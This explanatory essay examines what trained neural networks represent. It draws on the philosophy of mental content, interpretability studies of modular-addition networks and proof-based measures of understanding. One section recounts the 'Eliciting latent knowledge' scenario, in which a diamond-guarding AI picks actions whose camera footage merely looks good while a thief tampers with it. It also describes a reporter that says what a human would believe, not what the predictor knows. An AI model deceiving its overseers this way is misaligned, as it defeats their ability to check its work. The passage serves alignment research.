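# Understanding what a trained neural network represents, and how people could lose that understanding

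## What is hidden inside a trained network, and what people fear losing

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a loan application, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its designers choose the layout of the layers and the training procedure, but not what the numbers in between stand for, and nobody has a list of those meanings when training ends. Researchers in *interpretability*, a branch of machine learning, try to work out the meanings by examining the inside of the network. Philosophers have spent decades on a closely related question about brains and words, which is what makes a physical state be about one thing and not another. The two lines of work now overlap, partly because several researchers have suggested that people may become less able to understand these systems as they grow more capable.

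### Weights, activations and what they leave out

The basic unit is the neuron, a small function that takes in a list of numbers and passes its result to neurons in the next layer. Each connection between neurons has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one neuron's output affects the next neuron. The weights start out random. A language model's basic training task is to predict the next word of a text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely, and this happens trillions of times, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains. Once training starts, the people running it have little direct control over how the network develops.

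After training, a network's weights are fixed, but its *activations* change with each input. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes while the network processes an input.

Researchers can read every weight in a trained network and record every activation, which Quanta Magazine likens to having a perfect map of a brain and an electrode on each neuron. But "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation". Unless researchers run the model, the numbers are little help even in predicting its response to a new prompt.

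Size is only part of the reason. *Making AI Intelligible*, by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021), describes a fairly small fictional network called SmartCredit, with ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections. It gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a credit score of 550, and her bank turns her down. The bank shows her the wiring diagram, the training history and the whole calculation as it runs. But when Lucie points to a neuron in the middle that has just output the number 13,483 and asks what that number means, the bank cannot tell her.

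The multiplications and additions completely explain how 550 came out, but Lucie wanted to know whether it was because of her low income, her late card payments or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. She can't learn that from more arithmetic. She needs a *reading*, a claim that some particular number or group of numbers stands for something. The arithmetic also doesn't show what the network is estimating. With other training data, the same starting network could have ended up estimating people's politics or their favourite films.

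### Vehicle and content

Philosophers separate two sides of any representation. The *vehicle* is the physical or computational item that does the representing. The *content* is what the vehicle is about, or what it says is the case. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content, to borrow an example from the forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*

The vehicle of a representation, meaning the part of the network that carries it, might be a single neuron. Early work on image classifiers suggested that individual neurons encoded features such as *red* or *vertical edge*, but this account fit larger models poorly. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), many researchers now suspect that a typical vehicle is a pattern spread over many neurons, and that each neuron takes part in several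 patterns.

Machine-learning papers often use the word "feature" both for a part of the network and for the thing in the world that it represents. In examples the forum post collects from two well-known papers, features are connected by weights, which places them inside the network, but they also include the colour red and a dog's snout, which are in the world. This usage confuses what a network represents with which part of it does the representing, and a researcher can have a good answer to one of these questions without having any answer to the other.

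"Representation" also has two meanings. Engineers use it for any internal encoding that helps with the task. Philosophers usually require more, as Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. For them, a state that merely correlates with something in the world does not represent it. The state must also play the right role in the system, and an account of its content must allow for *misrepresentation*, where the state represents its object incorrectly. A *theory of content*, which philosophers also call "metasemantics", explains what gives a state its content.

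Even a program's output does not get its content from the words on the screen, as an example from Cappelen and Dever shows. SkinVision is a program that assesses photographs of moles. Suppose a programmer changes the display so that a result that used to appear as a 73% chance of malignancy now appears as "Subject is guilty of second degree murder". Nobody would conclude that SkinVision had become legal software. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), a later paper of theirs, argues that when a system prints "Lucie is high risk", the words alone do not show that its output means that Lucie is high risk.

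### Four conditions that share a name

A system is *opaque* when its users do not or cannot know its relevant workings. The word covers at least four situations, and people who complain about black boxes often conflate them.

Researchers sometimes know that a network represents something but not where. A language model that answers French questions in French must register the language of its input, but researchers may not have found the activations responsible. Quanta Magazine reports cases where strong evidence placed a concept in one part of a model, yet changing another part still affected how the model handled that concept. Some models contain several clusters of components that do the same job, and when researchers switch off one part, others may take over its function. There may also be no single correct way to divide a network into parts, as Williams and colleagues argue. Biologists,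 for example, study both cells and organs without having to decide which are the real components.

In other cases researchers know exactly where a state is but not what it represents. They can detect it, measure when it is active and carry out an *intervention*, changing the activation and observing what happens downstream. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes identifying a state in this way from interpreting it. The content may still be ordinary, and perhaps nobody has thought of the right hypothesis yet.

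The state might instead have *alien content*, which no human concept fits. Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where lifespans are falling for unknown reasons. Investigators feed a data-mining system medical records, weather, crime reports, traffic data and social media, and it isolates a crucial factor that shows up in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor could be a new disease, in which case people would only need a name for it. But it might not fit "disease", "violence" or any other category they have, and then they would struggle even to say what sort of thing it was. They might still learn the category from examples, since lacking a concept doesn't necessarily mean being unable to acquire it.

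There may also be no fact to know about what a part of the network means. The bank's first reply to Lucie is that one neuron's output means nothing by itself, and that the bank can learn something only from the network as a whole. Alfred, a sceptical engineer whom Cappelen and Dever invent to argue with, goes further and holds that even the final score means nothing until a person does something with it. One can accept a milder version of this view without agreeing with Alfred. Pierucci and colleagues themselves note that most ways of dividing up a network's possible activations correspond to nothing the network uses, so someone who asks what an arbitrary slice means is asking about noise. There could also be states that affect the computation even though nothing settles which of two contents they have.

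These situations call for different responses: a better search, a better guess, a new concept, or giving up the question. But they can look alike in the laboratory. If a researcher has located a state precisely and no interpretation of it fits, the researcher may not have thought of the right one, may lack the concept it requires, or may be looking for content that does not exist. There is something people lack access to only in the first two cases.

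### The worry, from 2019 to 2026

An early statement of the fear is a conjecture by Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Evan Hubinger reported it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), warning that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views. On this view, very simple models are easy to read, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. Better models then have cleaner concepts, and Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. Readability should keep improving up to about human-level performance, after which models would use "still crisp but now quite alien concepts".

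Olah replied in the comments on Hubinger's post that this was "a pretty accurate description". But when asked about the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero, Olah guessed that it had abstractions human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. The downward slope would then consist of useful abstractions that take more and more work to grasp, with no definite point where understanding becomes impossible. Hubinger was more hopeful, and thought that the decline might disappear if a person with AI assistance interpreted the network.

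The evidence was thin. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, objected that image classifiers only *appear* to use near-human concepts, since nobody had shown how the networks construct them, and that techniques for visualising what activates a neuron can produce bizarre, unrecognisable pictures. Filan also pointed out that a system can use concepts that are easy to understand but hard to recover from its parts. This difficulty applies to everything in this area, and neuroscientists face it when they study people.

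Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center, a group working on how to get AI systems to do what people intend. The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a tampered camera showing it still in place. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor's internal states must somehow reflect the tampering. The report's central question is how people can get at that information.

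People here want to know something mundane, whether the diamond is still there, and they already have the concepts to understand the answer. The difficulty is translation, which the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report* describes as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault or in the robber's bag, while the predictor might have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. That mismatch is easy to bridge, but in the worst case the predictor has nothing that corresponds neatly to "diamond" or "robber".

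Christiano and colleagues show why the obvious remedy, training an extra component to answer questions in situations simple enough for people to check, may fail. The component might translate the predictor's internal state into human terms, or it might work out what a person watching the footage would believe. The two methods give identical answers whenever people can judge the situation correctly, and differ when the camera fools the person. Good answers in training therefore do not show that anyone has access to what the predictor's states contain. The report's examples of mismatch include an AI that reasons in atoms where people reason in solid objects, but Christiano and colleagues worried most about messy differences that a human would not recognise as abstractions of any kind. They said only that models might become less comprehensible as they reached and passed human abilities.

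By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist was also calling AI alien. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes AI as "grown more than designed". According to Pachocki, researchers can discover small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in brains, but "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand", and the results of large training runs get harder to interpret as systems become more capable. This is important testimony that AI is hard to understand in general, but Pachocki calls the mind alien because of its origin and uneven abilities, not because of its content. Pachocki also writes that machine intelligence is starting to exceed human intelligence in transformative ways, so if Olah's conjecture is right, the downturn it predicts should begin about now.

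Pierucci and colleagues, also in September 2026, propose that a language model may represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, a claim Pachocki does not make. They offer a formal argument that human descriptions cannot cover every possible distinction, and a programme for finding real cases, but they leave it as an empirical question whether trained networks contain any. Their most telling observation is that interpretability researchers keep finding familiar things, such as sentiment, refusal and location, but have mostly looked for familiar things, so these findings offer little reassurance. A *probe*, for example, is a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations, and somebody has to name the property first. This observation weakens the case against distinctions that people have no concept for, but it is not evidence that networks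 contain them.

All four statements assume that the network contains something to lose track of. This assumption seems reasonable for the diamond, but it needs an argument for an arbitrary state in the middle of a network. A small example makes it easier to see what kind of argument.

### A loan-scoring network

The following case is invented. It adapts Cappelen and Dever's SmartCredit, and the numbers are not theirs.

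A bank trains a network to score loan applicants. Researchers find an activation pattern in a middle layer that occurs for 200 out of 1,000 applicants. Of these applicants, 150 later default, and past loan officers would have labelled 180 "high risk". All 200 also share a spending pattern, some combination of amounts, timing and types of shop, that has no name. What does the activation pattern represent?

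| Candidate content | Applicants it fits, out of 200 | Errors, if this is the content |
|---|---|---|
| This person will default | 150 | 50 |
| Loan officers would label this person "high risk" | 180 | 20 |
| This person has the unnamed spending pattern | 200 | 0 |

At least 130 of the 200 both default and would have earned the label, which is one reason the candidate properties are so easy to confuse. They are still different, because a loan officer can be wrong about who defaults, and a network trained on loan officers' opinions could learn their mistakes.

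The spending pattern's perfect fit is little reason to choose it, because we can find a perfect fit for any state. We can collect the cases in which the state is active, find or construct a property they share, and call that property the content. The state can then never be wrong. Landau and Keren describe the classic form of this difficulty, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor named the disjunction problem. Suppose a horse in bad light activates a state that dogs usually activate. The state might be misrepresenting the horse as a dog, or correctly representing "dog, or horse in bad light". We can't use correlation to decide between these, because the state correlates better with the second, which would rule out any mistake.

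The choice also determines whether people have lost anything. The researchers know where the state is, so they could only be missing what it means. If it means that the applicant will default, its content is an everyday concept, and people only had to identify it. If it means the spending pattern, people lack at least a word for it and maybe the concept. If nothing settles what it means, there was no hidden content to miss.

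More data about these 200 applicants would not help, since the counts already distinguish the candidate interpretations. Fifty applicants have the spending pattern and repay their loans. Those 50 cases are errors if we read the state as "will default", but there are no errors if we read it as the spending pattern.

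## Deciding what counts as understanding a network

Lucie's bank could follow every multiplication behind her credit score but still could not answer her question. The bank understood its network completely if understanding means being able to follow the calculation, but hardly at all if it means being able to answer questions like Lucie's. People who disagree about whether anyone understands neural networks often have different standards in mind.

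### Five standards

The simplest standard for understanding a network is being able to follow every step of its computation. People can do this for every artificial network, but few researchers think it is enough. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished a computation's physical implementation, its algorithm, and the goal the algorithm serves. People know a neural network's implementation but usually don't know its algorithm.

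Another standard is being able to predict what the network will do with new inputs. This is more useful, but it doesn't require looking inside the network, just as anyone who knows that a calculator adds can predict its display without knowing how its circuits work.

Control, the ability to change a network's behavior as intended, is also possible without an explanation. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it lowers a fever.

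A more demanding standard is compression, which requires a description much shorter than the network that still reproduces what it does. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) illustrates this with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, and any short list leaves out a great deal that would improve play. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad abilities to be at least as hard to compress, because so much of what they learn is arbitrary detail about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. A short description also isn't sufficient for understanding, since, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

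Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that large language models can never meet this standard. Cheng reasons that a complete set of readable rules for a language model would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built from hand-written rules. Since expert systems are much weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that such rules cannot exist. But the history shows only that the rules people managed to write by hand were weak. Whether someone could extract better ones from a trained network remains an open question.

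Lillicrap and Kording themselves favour a fifth standard, explaining a network by its data, objective and learning rule. A program of under 100 lines, simple enough for students to understand, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Engineers who know that program can also build variants for other problems, whereas the trained weights are of little use beyond their original task. But this kind of explanation is general. Although the bank could also show Lucie the training history, she couldn't tell from it whether her late payments had counted against her.

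The current version of this programme aims to explain less about individual networks. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want a "learning mechanics" that predicts coarse statistics of training, much as physics describes a gas by its temperature and pressure. They say the theory should not try to describe everything, and they expect interpretability to supply the detail, as biology does alongside physics.

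### Opacity, transparency and the link to the world

Philosophers have also defined what it is to lack understanding. Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter to what they can learn from it. More research or better information can remove this opacity unless the process is *essentially* opaque, meaning that the person's nature makes it impossible to know all those elements.

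*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) applies the stronger condition to deep neural networks, using three kinds of transparency that the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished. A system has *algorithmic* transparency for people who know the high-level rules it follows, and *structural* transparency for people who know how its code or weights carry out those rules. It has *run* transparency for people who know what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. Lucie's bank had a good deal of run transparency but no algorithmic or structural transparency. Duede holds that it is impossible to identify the rules a deep network follows, but the evidence shows only that nobody has done so for large networks. Researchers have come close for some very small ones.

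Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that the main obstacle to understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence tying the model to the thing it models, rather than the model's complexity. Sullivan compares two networks that are about equally opaque, one that classifies skin lesions and one that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Doctors can learn something about disease from the first because extensive independent research connects the look of a lesion with cancer. Very little evidence connects facial features with sexual orientation, so the second network doesn't explain orientation even when it guesses well.

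This is a good argument about understanding the world *by means of* a network, which is different from understanding the network itself. A dermatologist can use a network to understand skin disease without knowing what any of its neurons does. Outside evidence may also not be enough in some cases. AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and in a 2020 competition about two thirds of its predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements. Boge (2024) worries in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that such systems may succeed by using features of the data that no scientist has a concept for. If so, more evidence linking the model to proteins would make its predictions more trustworthy, but scientists would still not know which features it had used.

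### A chip that everyone already understood

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested methods for studying brains on a system whose workings were already known. They applied these methods to a transistor-by-transistor simulation of the 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles, as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

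Jonas and Kording removed transistors from a chip one at a time, as a researcher might study brain damage, and found some whose removal stopped one game, such as Donkey Kong, and left the other two running. Each of these transistors is a simple switch in, say, a circuit that adds numbers, and only one game happened to depend on it, so calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. They also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the screen, and regional rhythms that resembled brain waves. The methods found plenty of structure but did not reveal how the chip processes information, with its store of intermediate values, its arithmetic unit and its cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions.

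Anyone with the list of transistors could have switched off Donkey Kong on purpose without knowing how the chip ran it, so the experiment cleanly separates control from understanding. It is weaker evidence against interpretability than it may look, because Jonas and Kording catalogued the effects of damage without a hypothesis about the algorithm. An intervention is far more informative when somebody has first worked out what it should do. They also had an engineer's diagram to check their results against, which researchers do not have for a trained network.

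### Matching the answers and matching the steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call what the microprocessor study lacked *explanatory faithfulness*. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it produces the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps match too, meaning that for inputs drawn from a chosen set of data, the values it gives at each layer closely match the network's activations there. For example, one person might work out 25 × 12 as 250 + 50, and another as 100 × 3. A description of the first person's method would correctly predict the second person's answers but would be wrong about how the second person reached them.

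"Closely" must be quantified. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at some scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. The right choice depends on which concepts the interpreter starts with and what they want to do. A rough account can be enough to nudge a model's behaviour, but guaranteeing its safety requires a much finer one.

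Once people have fixed the data, the precision and the measure, whether an explanation matches a network is a fact about the network, so understanding is not a matter of taste. But two people can look at the same results and disagree about whether they understand the network, even if they agree about everything inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is only one internal explanation to match, and conjecture that people could understand it once they found it. Other researchers, however, have proved that many explanations can fit one network.

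### A network that adds on a clock face

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand, and notes that most research addresses only parts of that goal. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) made the best-known attempt to do this for a whole network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 and 20 give 7.

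The network had one layer with 512 neurons, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly began to get nearly all the others right, a pattern researchers call *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds by rotating around a circle. The method is easiest to see on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30° and the task is to add 3 hours to 10 o'clock:

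1. Turn each number into a point on the circle, given by the cosine and sine of its angle. Ten is at 300°, which gives (0.5, −0.87), and three is at 90°, which gives (0, 1).
2. Find the point for the sum with two school identities. The cosine of the sum is cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b, or 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87. The sine is sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b, or (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
3. Score every possible answer by how well its own point lines up with (0.87, 0.5). One o'clock is at exactly that point and scores 1. Two o'clock scores 0.87, and seven o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.

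The answer is 1 because it has the highest score. No step involves dividing or taking a remainder, because going round the circle has the same effect.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are so close that an answer off by one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network avoids this problem by adding up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, adding one moves a point 14/113 of the way round the circle. If all five scores count equally, the right answer gets 5 and an answer that is one too high gets about −2.

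Following every step of this network is trivial, but that alone would have revealed none of this. Predicting its answers is nearly as easy, since anyone who knows that it adds can do so without looking inside. The explanation in terms of circles also predicts things that the addition rule cannot, such as which deletions will harm the network's performance. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output made the network markedly worse, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except the five, the network's error fell by 70%. The damage was selective, as it was in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor, but this time the researchers had a theory that predicted which deletions would matter.

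Those experiments show destructive control. A more constructive test is to use the explanation to design a network. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes networks whose design prevents them from memorising in ways that don't use circles. These networks are expected to skip the long memorising phase.

The account compresses the network's behavior very well. The network has more than 200,000 weights and produces about 1.4 million scores, one for every combination of two inputs and a possible answer. A formula with five terms captures 95% of the variation in those scores. Oddly, the formula is better at addition than the network, with about a fifth of the error, so it describes a tidier adder than the one training produced. That is fine for someone asking how the network gets its answers right, but less so for someone who wants to know about the remaining 5%.

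The intermediate steps matched for most of the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula at a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons with the formulas, the error rose by only 3%. The other 79 neurons fit less well.

The learning rule explains why success came so suddenly, which the finished weights cannot. Training included *weight decay*, a rule that keeps shrinking the weights. Nanda and colleagues found that the circles formed gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on unseen pairs stayed poor. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, which needed larger weights, and the network relied on the circles instead. Without weight decay or something like it, grokking did not happen. But to see any of this, the researchers first had to know which frequencies to track, and they learned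 that by analysing the trained network.

### The pizza

Within months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described a rival method in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and compared two designs. One was a standard transformer, whose *attention* step mixes information from the two inputs in proportions that depend on those inputs. The other used fixed proportions. They concluded that the standard network used the method above, which they named the Clock, and that the other used a different method, the Pizza.

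The Pizza starts from the same points on the circle but takes the point halfway between them. On the 12-hour clock, the halfway point for 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. The halfway point for 11 and 2 is further from the centre but also at 15°, and the one for 6 and 7 is on the opposite side, at 195°. These pairs all add up to 1, and their halfway points lie on one straight line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the point is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in. Doubling the angle identifies the line, because twice 15° is 30° and twice 195° is 390°, which is also 30°, the position of 1 o'clock.

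This method gives weak scores when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their halfway point is then close to the centre whatever their sum. For example, the halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with fixed attention, where the score for the right answer depended heavily on how far apart the inputs were. When they restricted that network to one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, against 75% for the Clock formula. The full network, like the Clock network, used several circles, so pairs that one circle handled badly could still be answered correctly using another.

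Both networks learned to add, so no test of their final answers would have told them apart. The comparison also showed a limit of explaining networks by how people train them, because changing one design setting, with the same data and task, was enough to produce what looked like a different algorithm.

### How long is the proof?

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to measure how much of a network somebody understands. To prove that a network is at least 95% accurate, a person with no idea how it works has to run it on every possible input. A person who knows how it works can cover many inputs with one argument, so the proof is shorter. If their explanation is wrong or incomplete, the proof has to assume the worst about the missing part, so it guarantees less. Better understanding should therefore allow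 a shorter proof, a stronger guarantee, or both.

They tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copy whatever they attend to.

| What the proof uses | Approximate operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
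| The network's division into three separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also, what the paths do | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, ignoring that some parts barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

Knowing how the network divides up reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The proofs in the last two rows need about the same amount of computation, but one uses an extra fact about the network, which doubles the guaranteed accuracy.

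This is the most exact measure of understanding yet applied to these networks, and a plausible but wrong explanation is unlikely to score well on it. But structureless noise, as Gross and colleagues call it, is a serious problem. A simplified description of each part of a network leaves a small error. In practice these errors mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up, so it can end up guaranteeing nothing. There may be no short explanation of why they cancel, so a long proof might mean either that nobody understands the network or that some of its details have nothing in them to understand.

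Judged by proof length, people had understood less of the adding networks than they thought. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) noted that both earlier studies had described the inputs and outputs of the main layer of neurons, but had checked the step between by trying every input. By this measure, that counts as no understanding of the layer. Yip and colleagues found that in Pizza networks the layer estimates the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, and the total area is proportional to the score the answer should get. This explanation let them put a limit on the layer's error without running every input.

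### One algorithm or two?

A more recent paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), treats the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. In that theorem, each remainder narrows down the possible numbers until only one is left. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 can't be split into smaller factors like this, but each frequency still picks out a group of plausible answers, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks trained for the paper fit that prediction closely.

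Seven months later, much of the same team went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In both the Clock and Pizza networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, the shape that the Pizza method predicts. The team concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

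The two networks still gave measurably different scores, as Zhong and colleagues had reported, so the dispute is partly about how large a difference makes a different algorithm, which is the choice of precision that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe. But it is also partly a question of fact. If the disc is there, the 2023 account of how the standard network combines its two inputs was wrong, even though it predicted the effects of damage, compressed the scores and passed every check that its authors ran. The network has only a single layer, and its task is one a child can do. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes modular addition as "fully reverse-engineered".

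*The Discrete-Log Clock* is about networks that multiply modulo 113, which had looked much harder to read than networks that add. When researchers broke the multiplication networks down into frequencies, as they had for addition, all the frequencies seemed to be in use at once, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. But writing numbers as powers of the same base turns multiplication into addition, because the exponents add. Modulo 7, for example, 6 is the remainder of 3³ and 4 is the remainder of 3⁴, so 6 × 4 has the same remainder as 3⁷, which is 3. When *The Discrete-Log Clock* relabels each number by its exponent and looks for frequencies again, a few stand out, and the network turns out to be adding exponents around a circle. The weights were the same in both analyses, and the network had looked unreadable because researchers had listed the numbers in the wrong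 order.

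## Reading content from how the network was trained

The researchers who studied the adding networks knew what the inputs stood for because they had assigned a number to each one before training began, and that assignment is part of the networks' history. Nobody made such an assignment for a state in the middle of a loan-scoring network, but many philosophers would say that what the state represents also depends on its history, either on where it came from or on why training kept it.

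### Why correlation is not enough

The alternative is to ignore the past and look at what causes the state now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls the simplest version the crude causal theory, on which a state represents that a cat is present if and only if the presence of a cat always causes it. This theory faces Fodor's disjunction problem, because when a small fox causes the state, its content widens to "a cat or a small fox" instead of the state counting as a mistake.

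If we require only that cats *usually* cause the state, errors become possible, but too many other things then count as what the state represents, since light reflected from cats and certain patterns on the retina also usually cause it. We could count only what causes the state in good conditions, but then we need to say what makes conditions good. The natural answer is that conditions are good when the eyes and brain are doing what they are for, which already relies on the idea of a function.

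Large networks make the problem worse. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more possible chance correlations between their activations and any target property. Other researchers had reported that large models represent things in increasingly similar ways, but many of these similarities disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance. Someone who searches a large model for a state that correlates with default may therefore find one even if the model doesn't use it.

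### From a naming event to a label

Saul Kripke's theory of names avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what prompts people to use a name today. A name gets its reference when somebody gives it to a thing, as when a couple call their baby Richard Feynman. Friends learn the name from the parents and intend to use it for the same person, and strangers learn it from the friends. Decades later, a speaker may know only that Feynman was a physicist, which is true of thousands of people. The speaker still refers to Feynman, because the chain of people who passed on the name leads back to that baby. Someone who points at another physicist and says "that's Feynman" is wrong, and the name still refers to Feynman.

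A network doesn't intend to use a word as others did, so Cappelen and Dever keep the structure of Kripke's account and drop the details specific to human speakers. Something still has to anchor a state to a property and carry that connection forward. For SmartCredit, people provide the anchor by assessing past applicants. The training algorithm then compares the network's outputs with those assessments and adjusts the weights, which connects the finished network to the original cases. Its "high risk" output is about the property to which the assessments were anchored, even when the network applies it to someone who lacks that property.

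That property could be whatever the labelled cases really have in common, or it could be the one the labellers had in mind. These may differ, because some labels in a training set are wrong and some examples may describe applicants who never existed. Cappelen and Dever also consider whether the content depends on how training scores the outputs. Suppose the network gives a 1% chance of "high risk" to an applicant whose label is "high risk". The Brier score, which squares the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, gives a penalty of 0.98 out of a possible 1. Log-loss gives 4.6 and has no upper limit, so it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. But under either rule a network scores best on average by giving the true probabilities, so the difference is a weak reason for assigning different contents.

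Language models learn mostly from ordinary, unlabelled text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) applies to their outputs Gareth Evans's distinction between people who establish and maintain a name and people who merely pick it up. Grindrod argues that a language model can belong to the second group. When it prints "Paris", the word refers to Paris because the model has joined a practice that people already had, although it could not have started that practice itself.

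This account is plausible for the words a model prints, but it doesn't carry over to activations, and Grindrod deliberately separates the meaning of words from the content of mental states. A model can't borrow the content of its activations from English, because activations aren't part of the language. Labels have the same limitation, because people label applicants, not the patterns that form in middle layers. A historical theory of those patterns has to explain why training produced them.

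### What training selected a state to do

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but natural selection kept hearts because they pumped. On the most common philosophical account of biological functions, pumping is therefore the heart's function, even if a damaged heart can't do it. *Teleological* theories of content apply the same idea to representations. They allow for misrepresentation because a state can fail to do what selection kept it for.

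In Fred Dretske's version, a state *indicates* a light, in the strict sense, only if the light is certain to be on whenever the state occurs. Suppose a rat has such a state and gets food when it presses a lever while the light is on. Learning connects the state to pressing the lever because the state indicates the light, and from then on the state has the function of indicating the light. If the state later occurs while the light is off, it misrepresents the light as being on.

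Dretske saw a difficulty with this idea in some ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards oxygen-free water, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. When it does, the bacterium's own magnet may be misrepresenting where the safe water is, or it may be correctly representing the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured sensitivity to both the water's location and the field's direction, because the bacteria found the water by following the field.

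Ruth Millikan finds a state's content by looking at what uses the state. Beavers slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, and other beavers dive. Millikan would ask what had to be true in the past for diving to help beavers survive. Danger had to be nearby, so that is the slap's content. A frog snaps when its eye detects a small, dark, moving object. By the same method, the content of the frog's visual state is "frog food", because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it fed them.

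Karen Neander disagrees about the frog. Its visual system can't respond to how nutritious something is, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. On Neander's theory, the state represents something small, dark and moving, and a frog that snaps at a pellet may not have misperceived it. Paul Pietroski's example of imaginary creatures called kimu supports this kind of view. The kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning, where they happen to be safe from predators. On Millikan's theory, their red-detecting state represents the absence of predators, yet the kimu would walk straight to a red flag if we planted it among the predators.

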